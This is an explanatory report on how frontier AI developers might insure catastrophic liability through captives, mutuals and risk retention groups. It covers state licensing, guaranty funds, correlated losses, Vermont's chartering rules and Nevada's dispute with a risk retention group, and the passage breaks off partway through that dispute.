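# Captive and mutual insurance pools for catastrophic technology risk, and the states that regulate them

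## Captives, mutuals and risk retention groups, and why AI developers are considering them

A captive insurer is an insurance company owned by its customer. A business that cannot buy enough liability insurance, or finds the price too high, can set up a subsidiary, license it as an insurer and buy cover from it. Several businesses can do this together, and the insurer may then be a group captive, a mutual or, in the United States, a risk retention group. Doctors, shipowners, oil companies and nuclear utilities have founded their own insurers, usually because commercial insurers had withdrawn, raised their prices or offered too little cover. The state or country that licenses such an insurer is called its domicile and has the main duty to supervise its finances, even when the insured company operates elsewhere and the people it might injure live in yet another place.

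The subject has reached artificial intelligence because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, cannot buy cover in proportion to the harm they might cause. The cover at issue is third-party liability cover, which pays what the insured owes to people it has harmed. (First-party cover pays for the insured's own losses, such as a burnt building.)

### The shortage of cover

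There is little public evidence that any AI developer wants its own insurer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of the broker Aon. One source thought the true figure was significantly lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI faced. OpenAI had reportedly considered "self-insurance", meaning a reserve of investors' money, and discussed setting up a captive, but no decision was reported. Reuters, which relayed the story (Dey, 2025, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*), could not verify it, and the companies did not immediately respond.

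The evidence for the gap itself is much stronger. A month earlier, a federal judge had preliminarily approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with a class of authors, five times the highest reported figure for OpenAI's insurance. A year later, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurers had not paid all of it. Anthropic could pay the rest with investors' money, since Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put its total fundraising at $32 billion and OpenAI's at $60 billion. But the copyright settlement was an ordinary commercial loss in which nobody was hurt.

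On October 26, the AI developer Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as a company must before it sells shares to the American public. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI-related incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the ..." might have the capacity (the amount insurers will put at risk) or expertise to match the exposure. It added that it might fail to obtain cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

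The passage shows that Anthropic considers the insurance shortage worth disclosing, but it does not show how much cover insurers would sell. Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from claims by future shareholders, so they have good reason to list every misfortune they can think of. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

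A Wall Street Journal article, also published by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, gives one firm limit, the $50 million maximum on the reinsurer Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models. A company that wanted $1 billion of cover would need twenty such policies from insurers willing to cover the same models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford to, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer of the broker Marsh also saw too little capacity, though he thought this was changing. Both men work in insurance and gain when buyers worry about a shortage, but an insurer with billions of dollars of cover to sell would probably advertise it.

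According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some AI policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model in its declared use, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the insured cannot explain. Taken literally, the black-box exclusion would rule out every frontier model, since no developer can fully explain why its model produces a given output.

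Insurers have been obtaining the right to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, and many insurers base it on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. The broadest of ISO's new forms, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Verisk's description as reported by Insurance Journal (2026). The fullest count of exclusions is in Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance, searched state filings up to July 31, 2026 and found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. They covered several lines of business, including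 general liability, umbrella, and errors and omissions. Bloomberg Law gives 2,369 as the number of exclusions filed for general liability alone, which conflicts with Rosanes's account. Rosanes's figures are safer to use because they separate filed records from those in force.

A record in force means that a carrier may attach the exclusion in that state, so neither number is a count of policies. Some carriers have filed only to keep the option open. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. State commissioners approved more than 80 percent of carriers' requests to exclude AI-related damages, according to a report in The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

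These exclusions first affect businesses that use AI. They also affect developers indirectly, because a business whose insurer will not pay has more reason to seek compensation from the company that supplied the model. Sellers lists uncapped indemnities among Anthropic's disclosures. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone else's losses, and one without a cap can make the developer responsible for a customer's entire liability.

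Estimates of the worst possible loss are mostly guesswork. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) summarised the report and noted that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and a campaign to sell new products. The underwriting company has a stake in AI insurance. But even if its estimate is ten times too high, the damage would be about thirty times the highest figure for OpenAI's cover.

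### State licensing, and the routes around it

Owning an insurer is attractive partly because of how American law treats insurance. Only the states license insurers. In 1944 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* that insurance sold across state lines is interstate commerce, which made it subject to federal law. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left the regulation and taxation of insurance to the states. Under the Act, a federal statute does not override a state's insurance law unless it specifically relates to the business of insurance. This reverses the usual rule of preemption, by which a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state law. Congress can still legislate expressly on insurance, as it has for risk retention groups.

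An admitted insurer therefore needs a licence from every state in which it sells. Each state's regulator reviews the wording of its policies and, to a varying degree, its prices. The regulator in the insurer's home state, its domicile, takes the lead on solvency. That regulator approves the insurer's formation, sets how much capital it must hold, examines its books and, if it fails, asks a court for permission to take it over. The counts of AI exclusions are possible only because admitted insurers must file their policy forms.

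A company's state of incorporation has little bearing on its home state or on where it can license a captive. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, but its executive offices are in San Francisco, which makes California its home state, the state where the insured company has its principal place of business. It could still license a captive in Vermont, Bermuda or anywhere else with a captive law. Captive laws are lighter than the rules for admitted insurers, on the theory that a company needs little protection from its own subsidiary. That theory is weaker for liability coverage, because the people who depend on the money are the injured, who had no part in choosing the insurer. A company that picks a domicile for its weaker rules is engaging in regulatory arbitrage, but companies are also drawn to domiciles with experienced staff and a settled body of captive law.

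Every state allows surplus lines insurance for risks that are too unusual or too large for admitted insurers. A specially licensed broker places the policy with an insurer that the buyer's state has not admitted, usually after admitted insurers have declined the risk, and the insurer can set its own price and wording. Under a 2010 federal statute, only the insured's home state may tax and regulate the placement. Specialist AI cover for a large developer would naturally go through this market. Rosanes's count of exclusions is based on admitted-market filings and omits those in surplus lines policies, so the true number is probably higher.

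Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys for itself. Suppose an insurer sells a $1 billion policy but can bear a loss of only $100 million. It may pay reinsurers to take the remaining $900 million, by covering either 90% of every loss or the part of any loss above $100 million. The policyholder's contract is with the insurer alone, so if a reinsurer defaults, the insurer still owes the full $1 billion, and the injured normally have no claim on the reinsurer. Reinsurers seldom deal with ordinary companies, so one of the better reasons to own a captive is that it can buy reinsurance its parent usually cannot. But it can buy only what reinsurers will sell, and Munich Re, whose $50 million policy is the benchmark above, is among the largest of them.

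In a fronting arrangement, an admitted insurer issues a policy for a fee and reinsures nearly all of the risk with a captive. Captives use fronting because a customer, a lender or a financial responsibility law (a law that makes proof of ability to pay damages a condition of a licence or permit) may require a policy from an admitted insurer. The fronting insurer remains liable to the injured if the captive cannot pay, so it asks for collateral, often a bank's letter of credit or money in trust. For a $1 billion policy, the collateral might come close to $1 billion. Fronting therefore solves the licensing problem without easing the shortage of capital.

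### Four ways to own an insurer

Take a company that needs $1 billion of liability cover and finds that commercial insurers will sell it almost none.

Its simplest option is a pure captive, an insurer that one company owns to cover itself and its affiliates. The parent supplies the capital and pays the premiums, and the domicile supervises the captive. The statutory minimum capital is far below $1 billion, so the real constraint is the business plan that the regulator accepts. The most the captive can pay for a loss *L* is the smallest of *L*, the policy limit, and *K* + *P* + *R*, where *K* is the captive's capital, *P* is the premiums it has kept, and *R* is what it can collect from reinsurers. With $50 million of capital, $10 million of premiums and no reinsurance, a $1 billion policy can pay at most $60 million.

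In that case, the risk stays within the corporate family. A captive can still add a fund that exists before the accident and that the parent cannot quietly spend. This matters if the parent would otherwise be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award and so not deterred enough by the threat of them. The fund is less useful if the captive has lent its assets back to the parent, which captive laws commonly permit with the regulator's consent, because in a catastrophe the loan would lose its value along with the parent's shares.

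A group captive spreads losses beyond one corporate family. If five companies in the same position each contribute $200 million, the insurer has $1 billion of capital and can sell each of them a $1 billion policy, on the assumption that they will not all claim at once. The companies own the insurer, choose its board and decide whom to admit, and the state where it is domiciled supervises it. Other states have not licensed it, so it commonly relies on a fronting insurer to do business there.

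A mutual is an insurer owned entirely by its policyholders, and a member that cancels its policy stops being an owner. The five companies would provide the first $1 billion as contributions or loans, and later capital would come from retained profits. Because a mutual cannot sell shares to the public when it runs short of money, many reserve the right to charge members a retrospective premium, which is owed only after a loss. Some mutuals are large and open to the public, such as State Farm, which insures millions of American drivers. Each state where a mutual sells as an admitted insurer helps supervise it, while a mutual that operates as a captive is supervised by its domicile.

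The fourth form, the risk retention group, is a liability insurer owned by its policyholders and established under federal law. Once one state has licensed it, it may operate in all the others without their licences. Our five companies would again supply the $1 billion. The licensing state would supervise the group's finances, and the other states would have only limited powers over it. The group doesn't need a fronting insurer to operate across state lines, which saves the fee and the collateral, though a customer or a permit may still require an admitted policy.

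| Form | Who owns it | Who supplies the capital | Who supervises it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure captive | One company | That company | The domicile |
| Group captive | Several companies, which it insures | Those companies | The domicile; a fronting insurer answers to other states for the policies it issues |
| Mutual | Its policyholders | Policyholders, then retained profits and any retrospective premiums | The domicile, and each state where it sells as an admitted insurer |
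| Risk retention group | Its insureds, all in similar lines of business | Its insureds | The licensing state, with limited powers for the others |

"Mutual" describes ownership, "captive" usually describes the kind of licence, and "risk retention group" describes a federal permission, so a single pool can be all three at once. Published proposals for a mutual of frontier AI developers leave much of this open. The choice matters a great deal because two pools could promise the same $1 billion in cover while one answers to a single regulator and the other to fifty.

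### Guaranty funds

Every state has a guaranty fund that pays a failed admitted insurer's property and liability claims, within limits. Most of these funds do not hold large reserves. After a court orders the insurer's liquidation, the fund collects assessments from the state's other admitted insurers, in proportion to their premiums, and uses the money to pay claimants. Those insurers can usually recover the cost through higher premiums or tax credits, so the public ultimately pays much of it.

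State guaranty funds usually pay at most $300,000 per claim, though some states allow up to $500,000. The main exception is workers' compensation claims, which most funds pay in full. The assessments that finance the funds are also capped, commonly at 2 percent of an insurer's premiums in the state each year. If admitted insurers in a state collected $10 billion in the relevant lines, the fund could raise $200 million a year. Paying $300,000 for each of a thousand deaths would take a year and a half of those assessments, and the families would receive a small part of what a court might award.

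When an insurer becomes insolvent, many states' guaranty funds refuse to pay the claims of a policyholder whose net worth exceeds a threshold, often $25 million or $50 million. For claims by injured third parties, some states' funds pay the victim and then recover the money from the wealthy policyholder, while others pay only if the policyholder is also insolvent. The reasoning is that a rich company can judge its insurer's soundness and should bear the result of a bad choice. Every frontier AI developer of any size would exceed these thresholds.

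State guaranty funds generally cover only admitted insurers. Almost everywhere, they exclude captives and surplus lines insurers, though New Jersey is an exception for surplus lines. Federal law also excludes risk retention groups. An admitted insurer issues a fronted policy, so if that insurer failed, the fund would pay claims within its limits. If a pool without this protection failed, injured people would have only the pool's own assets and whatever they could collect from the company that harmed them.

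### Few members and correlated losses

Insurance works by averaging. Let each of *n* members face an uncertain yearly loss with standard deviation σ, a measure of how far results stray from the average, and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' losses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard deviation of the average loss per member is then

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

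If members' losses are unrelated, a pool of five cuts the uncertainty each member bears to about 45 percent of σ, the standard deviation of one member's loss, and a pool of 500 cuts it to about 4.5 percent. If the correlation between members' losses, ρ, is 0.5, five members cut it to 77 percent and 500 members to 71 percent. Adding members therefore reduces the uncertainty that comes from having a small pool, but does little about correlated losses, which strike many policies at once because they share a cause.

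Suppose each of the five companies has a 1 percent chance each year of a loss that uses up its whole $1 billion limit, and the pool holds $1 billion. If the losses are unrelated, two or more will fall in the same year about once in a thousand years, and in any other year a full pool can pay every claim. But the chance of at least one such loss is nearly 5 percent a year, and one is enough to empty the pool. Premiums equal to the expected loss total $50 million a year, so premiums alone would take twenty years to refill it. Until then, the pool has little money to back the other four companies' policies unless they contribute more to cover an accident that a competitor caused, and any of them may prefer to leave.

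If the five losses share a cause, the expected loss is still $50 million a year and the premiums are the same. But there is a 1 percent chance each year that all five companies claim together, in which case the pool owes $5 billion and the injured receive 20 percent of what they are owed. Retrospective premiums help least then, because every member that owes one is also a defendant.

Several AI developers can face losses from the same legal cause. The copyright suits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic all challenge the use of protected works in training, and one appellate ruling could settle much of the question for all of them. Similar training methods could also give several companies' models the same flaw, and an intruder who found a weakness in widely used software could reach more than one laboratory. Nobody has measured how likely such physical or technical coincidences are.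 RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI losses could accumulate across lines of insurance, but it covers the insurance market as a whole rather than a pool of developers.

Commercial insurers most fear a fault in one widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once from the businesses that rely on it. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but they cannot absorb thousands of simultaneous claims. An insurer of those businesses would face claims on thousands of policies, while a developers' pool would face one very large claim from one member, capped by the policy limit. The pool could therefore survive an event that ruins an insurer of AI users, provided that only one developer was at fault.

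The protection is partial because the pool would want reinsurance, often from the same reinsurers that cover AI users' insurers. One faulty model could bring those reinsurers claims from both the pool and the insurers. A careful reinsurer would add the two exposures together and offer the pool less reinsurance.

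## The federal law on risk retention groups, and how Vermont charters one

Congress has twice responded to a shortage of liability insurance by letting businesses insure one another across state lines. In the late 1970s, manufacturers found that cover for product liability, the duty to compensate people injured by a defective product, had become scarce or very expensive. They could set up a captive in one state, but it needed a fronting insurer or a separate licence to operate in any other. Congress passed the first federal law, the Product Liability Risk Retention Act, in September 1981. *Risk Retention Groups* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, attributes the Act to that shortage. The shortage was already easing by the time the Act passed, and few businesses used it.

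The shortage of the mid-1980s reached far beyond manufacturers. Insurers raised the price of almost every kind of commercial liability cover, lowered their limits and refused to renew some customers, including towns, doctors and day-care centres. Economists still disagree about the cause. Some blame the courts for making liability broader and less predictable, while others blame a loss of capital among insurers that had underpriced their policies for years. A pool of customers is a better remedy for the second problem than for the first, because its members can supply the missing capital but cannot predict jury awards much better than a commercial insurer can.

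In October 1986, Congress extended the 1981 Act to nearly all commercial liability and renamed it the Liability Risk Retention Act, now sections 3901 to 3906 of title 15 of the United States Code.

### Which insurers qualify

Only an insurer that meets the Act's definition of a risk retention group may operate nationwide on one licence. Such a group may sell only liability insurance. The Act's definition of liability covers damages and legal costs that arise from the insured's business because of injury to other people, damage to their property or other loss to them. It excludes household liability and nearly all of an employer's liability to its own workers. A group of AI developers could therefore insure its members against third-party claims but not against their own losses.

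A risk retention group's members must be in businesses that expose them to similar or related liability. Five frontier AI developers would easily meet this condition. A cloud company that resells their models might also qualify, since it could face the same lawsuits. A hospital that uses the models probably would not, because it mostly faces malpractice claims. The condition keeps a group from becoming a general insurer, but it also rules out much of the diversification that would make a pool safer. Companies with similar liabilities are more likely to have correlated losses, and a group of AI developers could not offset those losses by admitting dentists and trucking firms.

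Only insured members may own the group, either directly or through a single organisation they own. According to NAIC, every insured is also an owner. Congress made it easier for members to supply capital by exempting their shares from registration under federal securities law, though the federal rules against fraud still apply.

One state must license the group as a liability insurer. "State" here means the fifty states and the District of Columbia, so a pool in Bermuda has no right under the Act to sell across the United States. Groups that Bermuda or the Cayman Islands licensed before 1985 are an exception, but they may continue to cover only product liability and completed operations (harm from work that a contractor has finished).

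A risk retention group may not exclude a company solely to give its members a competitive advantage over that company. Five developers could refuse a sixth because its security was poor, since competitive advantage would not be their only reason. Without such a reason, the rejected company would still have to prove a motive that the members would avoid putting in writing. This rule would matter a great deal if a law required insurance for training large models, because the companies that controlled the pool could then influence who competed with them.

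The Act also provides for purchasing groups, whose members together buy liability policies from an insurer but do not bear one another's losses.

### Where the groups are

On January 5, 2026, the Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation (2026) listed 98 risk retention groups registered in that state. About fifteen have names that mention doctors, dentists or health care, and others belong to truckers, builders, lawyers, universities and housing authorities. The national total is higher, since a group registers only where it does business. According to NAIC, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the groups had a small but important effect in their niche markets.

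Vermont licenses more risk retention groups than any other state. South Carolina, the District of Columbia and Montana also license them. At the end of 2025 Vermont had 707 licensed captives, including 82 risk retention groups and 477 pure captives, according to the law firm DRM's *Captive Insurance Update* (2026). The trade site Captive.com's profile *Vermont Department of Financial Regulation, Captive Insurance Division* lists 710 captives as of October 1, 2026.

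Vermont's captives of all types wrote $36.3 billion of gross premiums in 2025 and held $88.7 billion of capital and surplus, which is roughly an insurer's assets minus its liabilities. These totals don't show the size of the risk retention groups, because some of the pure captives belong to very large corporations. The captives paid Vermont about $36.4 million in premium tax, or roughly $1 for every $1,000 of premium. Vermont therefore gains revenue when a captive is based there, and if a group there failed to pay someone in California in full, the state would not owe the rest. But a run of failures would damage the reputation that attracts captives to Vermont.

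### Forming a group in Vermont

Suppose the five companies from the earlier example, all frontier AI developers that want $1 billion of cover each, choose Vermont. Vermont law treats a risk retention group as a kind of captive, so the captive division of the Department of Financial Regulation handles the application. Under the department's *Captive Application for Admission to Vermont* (2022), the companies begin with a meeting, where they describe their risks and proposed ownership and officials explain how they would supervise the insurer. The department keeps both the meeting and the application confidential.

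The companies then write a plan of operation with five years of financial projections, which must include an expected case and a worst case. They must list the risks they want to insure, the limits per claim and per year, the largest loss the group would keep after reinsurance, its expected premiums and its starting capital. They must also identify their reinsurers and explain who would be responsible for preventing losses. An actuary, a specialist who estimates future claims, adds a feasibility study based on the past five years of losses.

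For AI developers, that study would be the weakest part of the application. An actuary working for dentists has thousands of past claims to study, but five developers have at most 25 company-years in the same five-year window. If each company had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, the group would still have a 78 percent chance (0.99²⁵) of seeing none in those 25 company-years. That chance would be 98 percent if the annual risk were 0.1 percent, and 28 percent if it were 5 percent. For a $1 billion loss, annual risks of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent imply yearly premiums of $1 million, $10 million and $50 million per company, before expenses. An actuary could not tell from a clean record which premium is right. The developers also train new models every year, so even a long history might be a poor guide to the risk from the next model.

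An outside actuarial firm reviews the application and advises the commissioner, who decides. The Department aims to finish about 30 days after receiving a complete application. The companies pay $500 for the licence and $6,000 for the actuarial review, though the Department's web page *Captive Insurance* lists the review at $5,000. Either review fee would pay for perhaps a few days of an actuary's time. That may be enough to assess a group of orthodontists, but the commissioner would need much more advice before approving billions of dollars of cover for AI catastrophes.

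If the commissioner finds that the insurer would serve the public good, the companies register it with Vermont's Secretary of State and receive a licence called a certificate of authority. At least one director must live in Vermont. The insurer must also have its principal place of business there, and most captives meet this condition by hiring a local management firm that the Department has approved.

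The Vermont General Assembly's *Minimum capital and surplus; letter of credit* requires a risk retention group to have at least $1 million of capital and surplus, one-thousandth the size of a single policy in the example. The same section, reproduced in part in Counsel Stack's *Vermont § 6004*, lets the commissioner require more. The General Assembly's *Risk Retention Groups and Purchasing Groups*, the chapter of Vermont law on these groups, also lets the commissioner limit how much risk a group keeps. For a pool that covers catastrophes, these two powers matter far more than the minimum.

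In August 2026, Christine Brown, the deputy commissioner in charge of Vermont's captive division, advised captives that add even familiar risks, such as medical or trucking liability, to price them conservatively and consider extra capital, Captive.com reported in *Christine Brown Outlines Captive Insurance Priorities at VCIA* (2026). She also warned that bad-faith claims, which typically accuse an insurer of unreasonably refusing to settle, can cost the insurer more than the policy limit.

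Vermont also applies risk-based capital rules to the groups. A formula sets each insurer's minimum capital, based mainly on its assets, premiums and expected claims. As capital falls below successive thresholds, the regulator must intervene more strongly and can eventually take over the insurer. The formula suits companies with a steady flow of ordinary claims. It includes charges for hurricanes and earthquakes but none for a liability catastrophe, so a young group with $50 million of premiums and no claims could satisfy it with far less capital than the $1 billion it had promised each member.

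The commissioner may also decline to enforce those thresholds if the group's members or sponsor are strong enough to support it. They can show this with an investment-grade credit rating, or with net assets of either $100 million or ten times the largest loss the group would keep from one event. The commissioner may also be lenient if all the policyholders are "industrial insureds", which broadly means large companies with professional insurance buyers. Five frontier AI developers could probably qualify. Leniency is reasonable if rich owners will rescue their insurer, but these provisions do not require them to, and the owner whose accident emptied the pool would be the least able to help.

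Independent directors must make up a majority of the board, but the General Assembly defined independence mainly as having no financial ties to the group's contractors and auditors. A director who owns part of the group or works for a company it insures still counts as independent, unless they have another material tie. Executives of the five developers could therefore hold nearly every seat, set their own premiums and judge one another's safety. As competitors who share the cost of claims, they would have good reason to be strict, but the law does not require the board to include anyone who represents the people a model might injure.

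Once licensed, the group can operate in the other states. It sends each state's insurance commissioner a copy of its plan and designates the commissioner to receive legal papers on its behalf, but the commissioner cannot approve or reject the plan. The group must also print on every policy a warning in 10-point type, saying that some of the state's insurance laws may not apply and that state "insurance insolvency guaranty funds are not available for your risk retention group." The policyholder, who is also an owner, presumably knows this already, but the outsiders who might need a guaranty fund will never see the policy.

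### Yearly accounts

A regulator needs to notice financial trouble before a group runs out of money. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation (2024) requires each group to file a financial statement by March 1 each year, with an actuary's opinion on its reserves, the money set aside for unpaid claims. Audited accounts, certified by an accountant the Department has approved, are due by June 30. The group submits new projections every five years, or sooner if its results depart from the old ones. State examiners inspect its finances at least once every five years, under the General Assembly's *Examinations and investigations*.

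These checks are good at detecting when an insurer has underestimated its existing claims. They are less useful for a future catastrophe, because reserves cover only events that have already occurred. The day before a disaster, a group with $60 million of assets and $5 billion of policy limits could have a favourable actuarial opinion and clean audited accounts, and regulators would have to look at its capital and reinsurance to see how little it could pay.

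Act 77, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to captive insurance companies* (2026), took effect on July 1, 2026. It requires risk retention groups to file annual and quarterly statements on NAIC's forms, with quarterly deadlines of May 15, August 15 and November 15, and lets the commissioner add requirements by rule. In *H.649* (2026), Maria Royle, a lawyer for the legislature, told a senator that the quarterly requirement made existing practice law. She added that these filings are public, unlike those of other captives, because groups operate in many states under one main regulator. Injured people's lawyers, journalists and regulators in other states can therefore read a group's accounts.

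### Loans to the owners

Act 77 also forbids risk retention groups from making loans to or investments in their members or the members' affiliates, except for those in effect before January 1, 2026. Previously, groups could make them with the commissioner's approval. The practice was rare, and the Department told legislators that only one group had an investment in a member. According to Royle, officials justified the ban on the grounds that the groups have no guaranty fund, that members have a conflict of interest when they draw capital out of their own insurer, and that groups need to keep enough money for future claims.

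The danger is the same as when a pure captive lends to its parent. Suppose the group lends each of the five companies $120 million of the $200 million it contributed. The group's accounts still show assets of $1 billion, but only $400 million is cash, and the rest is owed by the companies it insures. If one member causes a $1 billion catastrophe and goes bankrupt, its own loan may be worth nothing. The group can then pay at most $880 million, and only after the other four companies have repaid $480 million. If all five suffer a loss from a shared cause, the group has $400 million of cash to meet $5 billion of claims, so the injured receive 8 percent of what they are owed, compared with 20 percent without the loans.

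The members would also have approved those loans themselves, through a board on which their own executives could sit. A developer that needs cash for computing power has a strong reason to borrow back its contribution, and directors from other members may want similar loans for their own companies.

The ban applies only to groups that Vermont licenses, and not to pure captives. It also doesn't cover investments in companies outside the group whose value could collapse in the same disaster. A pool of AI developers that invested heavily in chipmakers would comply with the ban and still lose money on those investments just as claims came in, unless the commissioner or another investment rule prevented it.

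### What the other states may do

Outside its domicile, the state that licenses it, a group is exempt from any state law that would "regulate, directly or indirectly" its operation, with exceptions that Congress listed. Under those exceptions, a non-domiciliary state where the group does business has the following powers.

| Power of a non-domiciliary state | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Collect premium and other insurance taxes | The state must not discriminate against the group |
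| Enforce its law on unfair settlement of claims | |
| Enforce its law against deceptive, false or fraudulent acts | If the state wants an injunction, it must ask a court |
| Make the group join a scheme that shares liability losses among insurers | The state must not discriminate against the group |
| Make the group register and name the commissioner as its agent | The agent's only role is to receive legal papers |
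| Examine the group's finances | Only if the domicile has not begun an examination or refuses to |
| Enforce a lawful order against a failing group | Only after a finding of financial impairment, or when the group dissolves voluntarily |
| Ask a court to stop a group in a hazardous financial condition | The court decides |
| Require the printed warning | The Act fixes the wording |
| License the group's agents and brokers | The state must not discriminate against non-residents |
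| Apply its compulsory motor insurance rules to the group's policies | |
| Decide what counts as proof of financial responsibility for a licence or permit | The state must not discriminate against the group |

Most of these powers concern the group's conduct toward customers and claimants, or are useful only once the group is in trouble. A state other than the one that chartered the group cannot set its minimum capital, approve its prices or review its policy wording in advance. Courts have had to decide how far the listed powers extend, notably after Nevada tried to bar a group from part of its business.

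The power to stop a hazardous group would be hard to use against a pool for rare disasters because of how the law defines "hazardous." A group is in a hazardous financial condition if it is unlikely to be able to pay known and "reasonably anticipated" claims, or its other bills. Suppose that California's commissioner went to court over the group with $60 million of assets and $5 billion of limits. The group could answer that a disaster with a 1 percent chance each year is not a reasonably anticipated claim, and a judge might well agree. The commissioner would have a strong case after a disaster, but an injunction would not provide the money to pay claims.

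Financial responsibility laws give a state more influence beforehand. If California adopted one for AI developers, it could specify what kinds of insurance counted as proof, and the Act would allow it to exclude cover from a risk retention group, subject to the rule against discrimination. The state could thus control the developer's permit without regulating its insurer. Such a law would reach only activities that already require a state licence or permit, and training a model generally does not.

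The Act also bars a group from selling coverage that is generally unlawful in the state whose law applies to the policy. Vermont lets its groups insure punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. California's courts do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a San Francisco developer with a policy under California law would have to pay them itself.

Under the Act, a state may neither require nor permit a risk retention group to join a guaranty fund. Vermont law also bars a group's insureds, and people with claims against them, from receiving anything from the state's fund. The federal ban spares admitted insurers from paying for the failure of a company whose prices and policies their regulators never approved.

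### NAIC's common minimum

Because one state does most of the supervising, the other states have a strong interest in how well it does so. At Congress's request, GAO studied risk retention groups and concluded that they would benefit from more consistent regulation. NAIC responded with guidelines for domiciles and later added them to its accreditation programme, through which it certifies that state insurance departments meet common standards of financial supervision.

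Under those standards, NAIC expects a group to make the same kinds of quarterly and annual filings as an ordinary property and liability insurer, including risk-based capital reports, audited accounts and actuarial opinions. The chartering state must review the group every quarter, examine it periodically and follow NAIC's procedures for troubled companies if it weakens. Since September 2022, the standards have also included NAIC's rules on when an insurer may take credit in its accounts for a reinsurer's promise to pay. Those rules would be central for any pool that kept a small part of a $1 billion policy and reinsured the rest.

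The NAIC lets risk retention groups depart from some of the usual rules. Many use generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standards that ordinary companies follow, instead of the statutory accounting that regulators designed for insurers. Statutory accounting generally leaves out assets that an insurer could not readily use to pay claims, so the same group can look richer under GAAP. Few groups, if any, have to file their prices and policy wording for review. The searches that found thousands of AI exclusions in admitted insurers' filings would therefore miss an exclusion in a group's policy. A pool that called itself catastrophe cover could also exclude some of the worst catastrophes, and no state other than its domicile would have to examine the wording first.

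Accreditation also gives other states only indirect influence over a lax domicile. If NAIC withdrew it, other regulators could stop relying on that state's examinations and insist on inspecting its ordinary insurers themselves. This would have little effect on a risk retention group, because its right to operate in other states comes from the federal Act. The ordinary insurers would complain to their legislature, so a state with few of them would face less pressure.

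## Nevada's attempt to bar a risk retention group, and what other states may require

The fullest test of a state's power over a risk retention group chartered elsewhere arose from car registrations in Nevada. Alliance of Nonprofits for Insurance (ANI), a group licensed in Vermont, sells commercial car insurance to non-profit organisations. It registered in Nevada in 2001 and sold "first-dollar" policies there for nine years. These pay a claim from the first dollar up to the policy limit, whereas an excess policy pays only after another policy has run out. At the time, Nevada required car owners to carry at least $15,000 of liability cover for each injured person and $30,000 for each accident, and ANI's members used its policies to meet that requirement.

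In early 2010 Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the state's Division of Insurance which companies could write this cover. According to Mondaq's *Pre-emption Of State Insurance Laws For Risk Retention Groups* (2011), the Division listed only insurers with a certificate of authority, Nevada's full licence. ANI had a certificate of registration, which a risk retention group normally gets outside its home state. In April the Department began telling ANI's members that they could not register their vehicles.

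After a hearing, the insurance commissioner ruled in July 2010 that ANI was not an "authorized" insurer and could not sell first-dollar policies. ANI could still sell excess cover. It could also find an authorized insurer to front for it, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Retention Association Hails Court Ruling in Nevada Battle* (2013), but Congress had passed the Act partly to spare groups the cost of fronting. ANI was financially sound enough to earn an A- from the rating agency A.M. Best, according to the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, which represented trade associations on ANI's side.

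### The arguments and the ruling

After Nevada made part of ANI's business unlawful, ANI sued in federal court. It relied on section 3902 of the Act, which exempts a group from any state order that would "make unlawful, or regulate, directly or indirectly," its operation.

Nevada relied on section 3905(d), the financial responsibility clause, which lets a state decide what counts as proof of ability to pay when it requires such proof for a licence or permit. Under the text in *Liability Risk Retention* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011), acceptable proof "may include or exclude" cover from an admitted insurer, a risk retention group or any other source. Nevada's commissioner argued that the state had done this. He added that authorised insurers must belong to the state's guaranty fund, which the Act forbids groups to join. If ANI failed, a pedestrian hit by a van it insured could not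 claim from the fund.

But the clause is subject to the Act's ban on discriminating against risk retention groups, so the case depended on whether Nevada had discriminated against ANI or merely applied a general rule to it.

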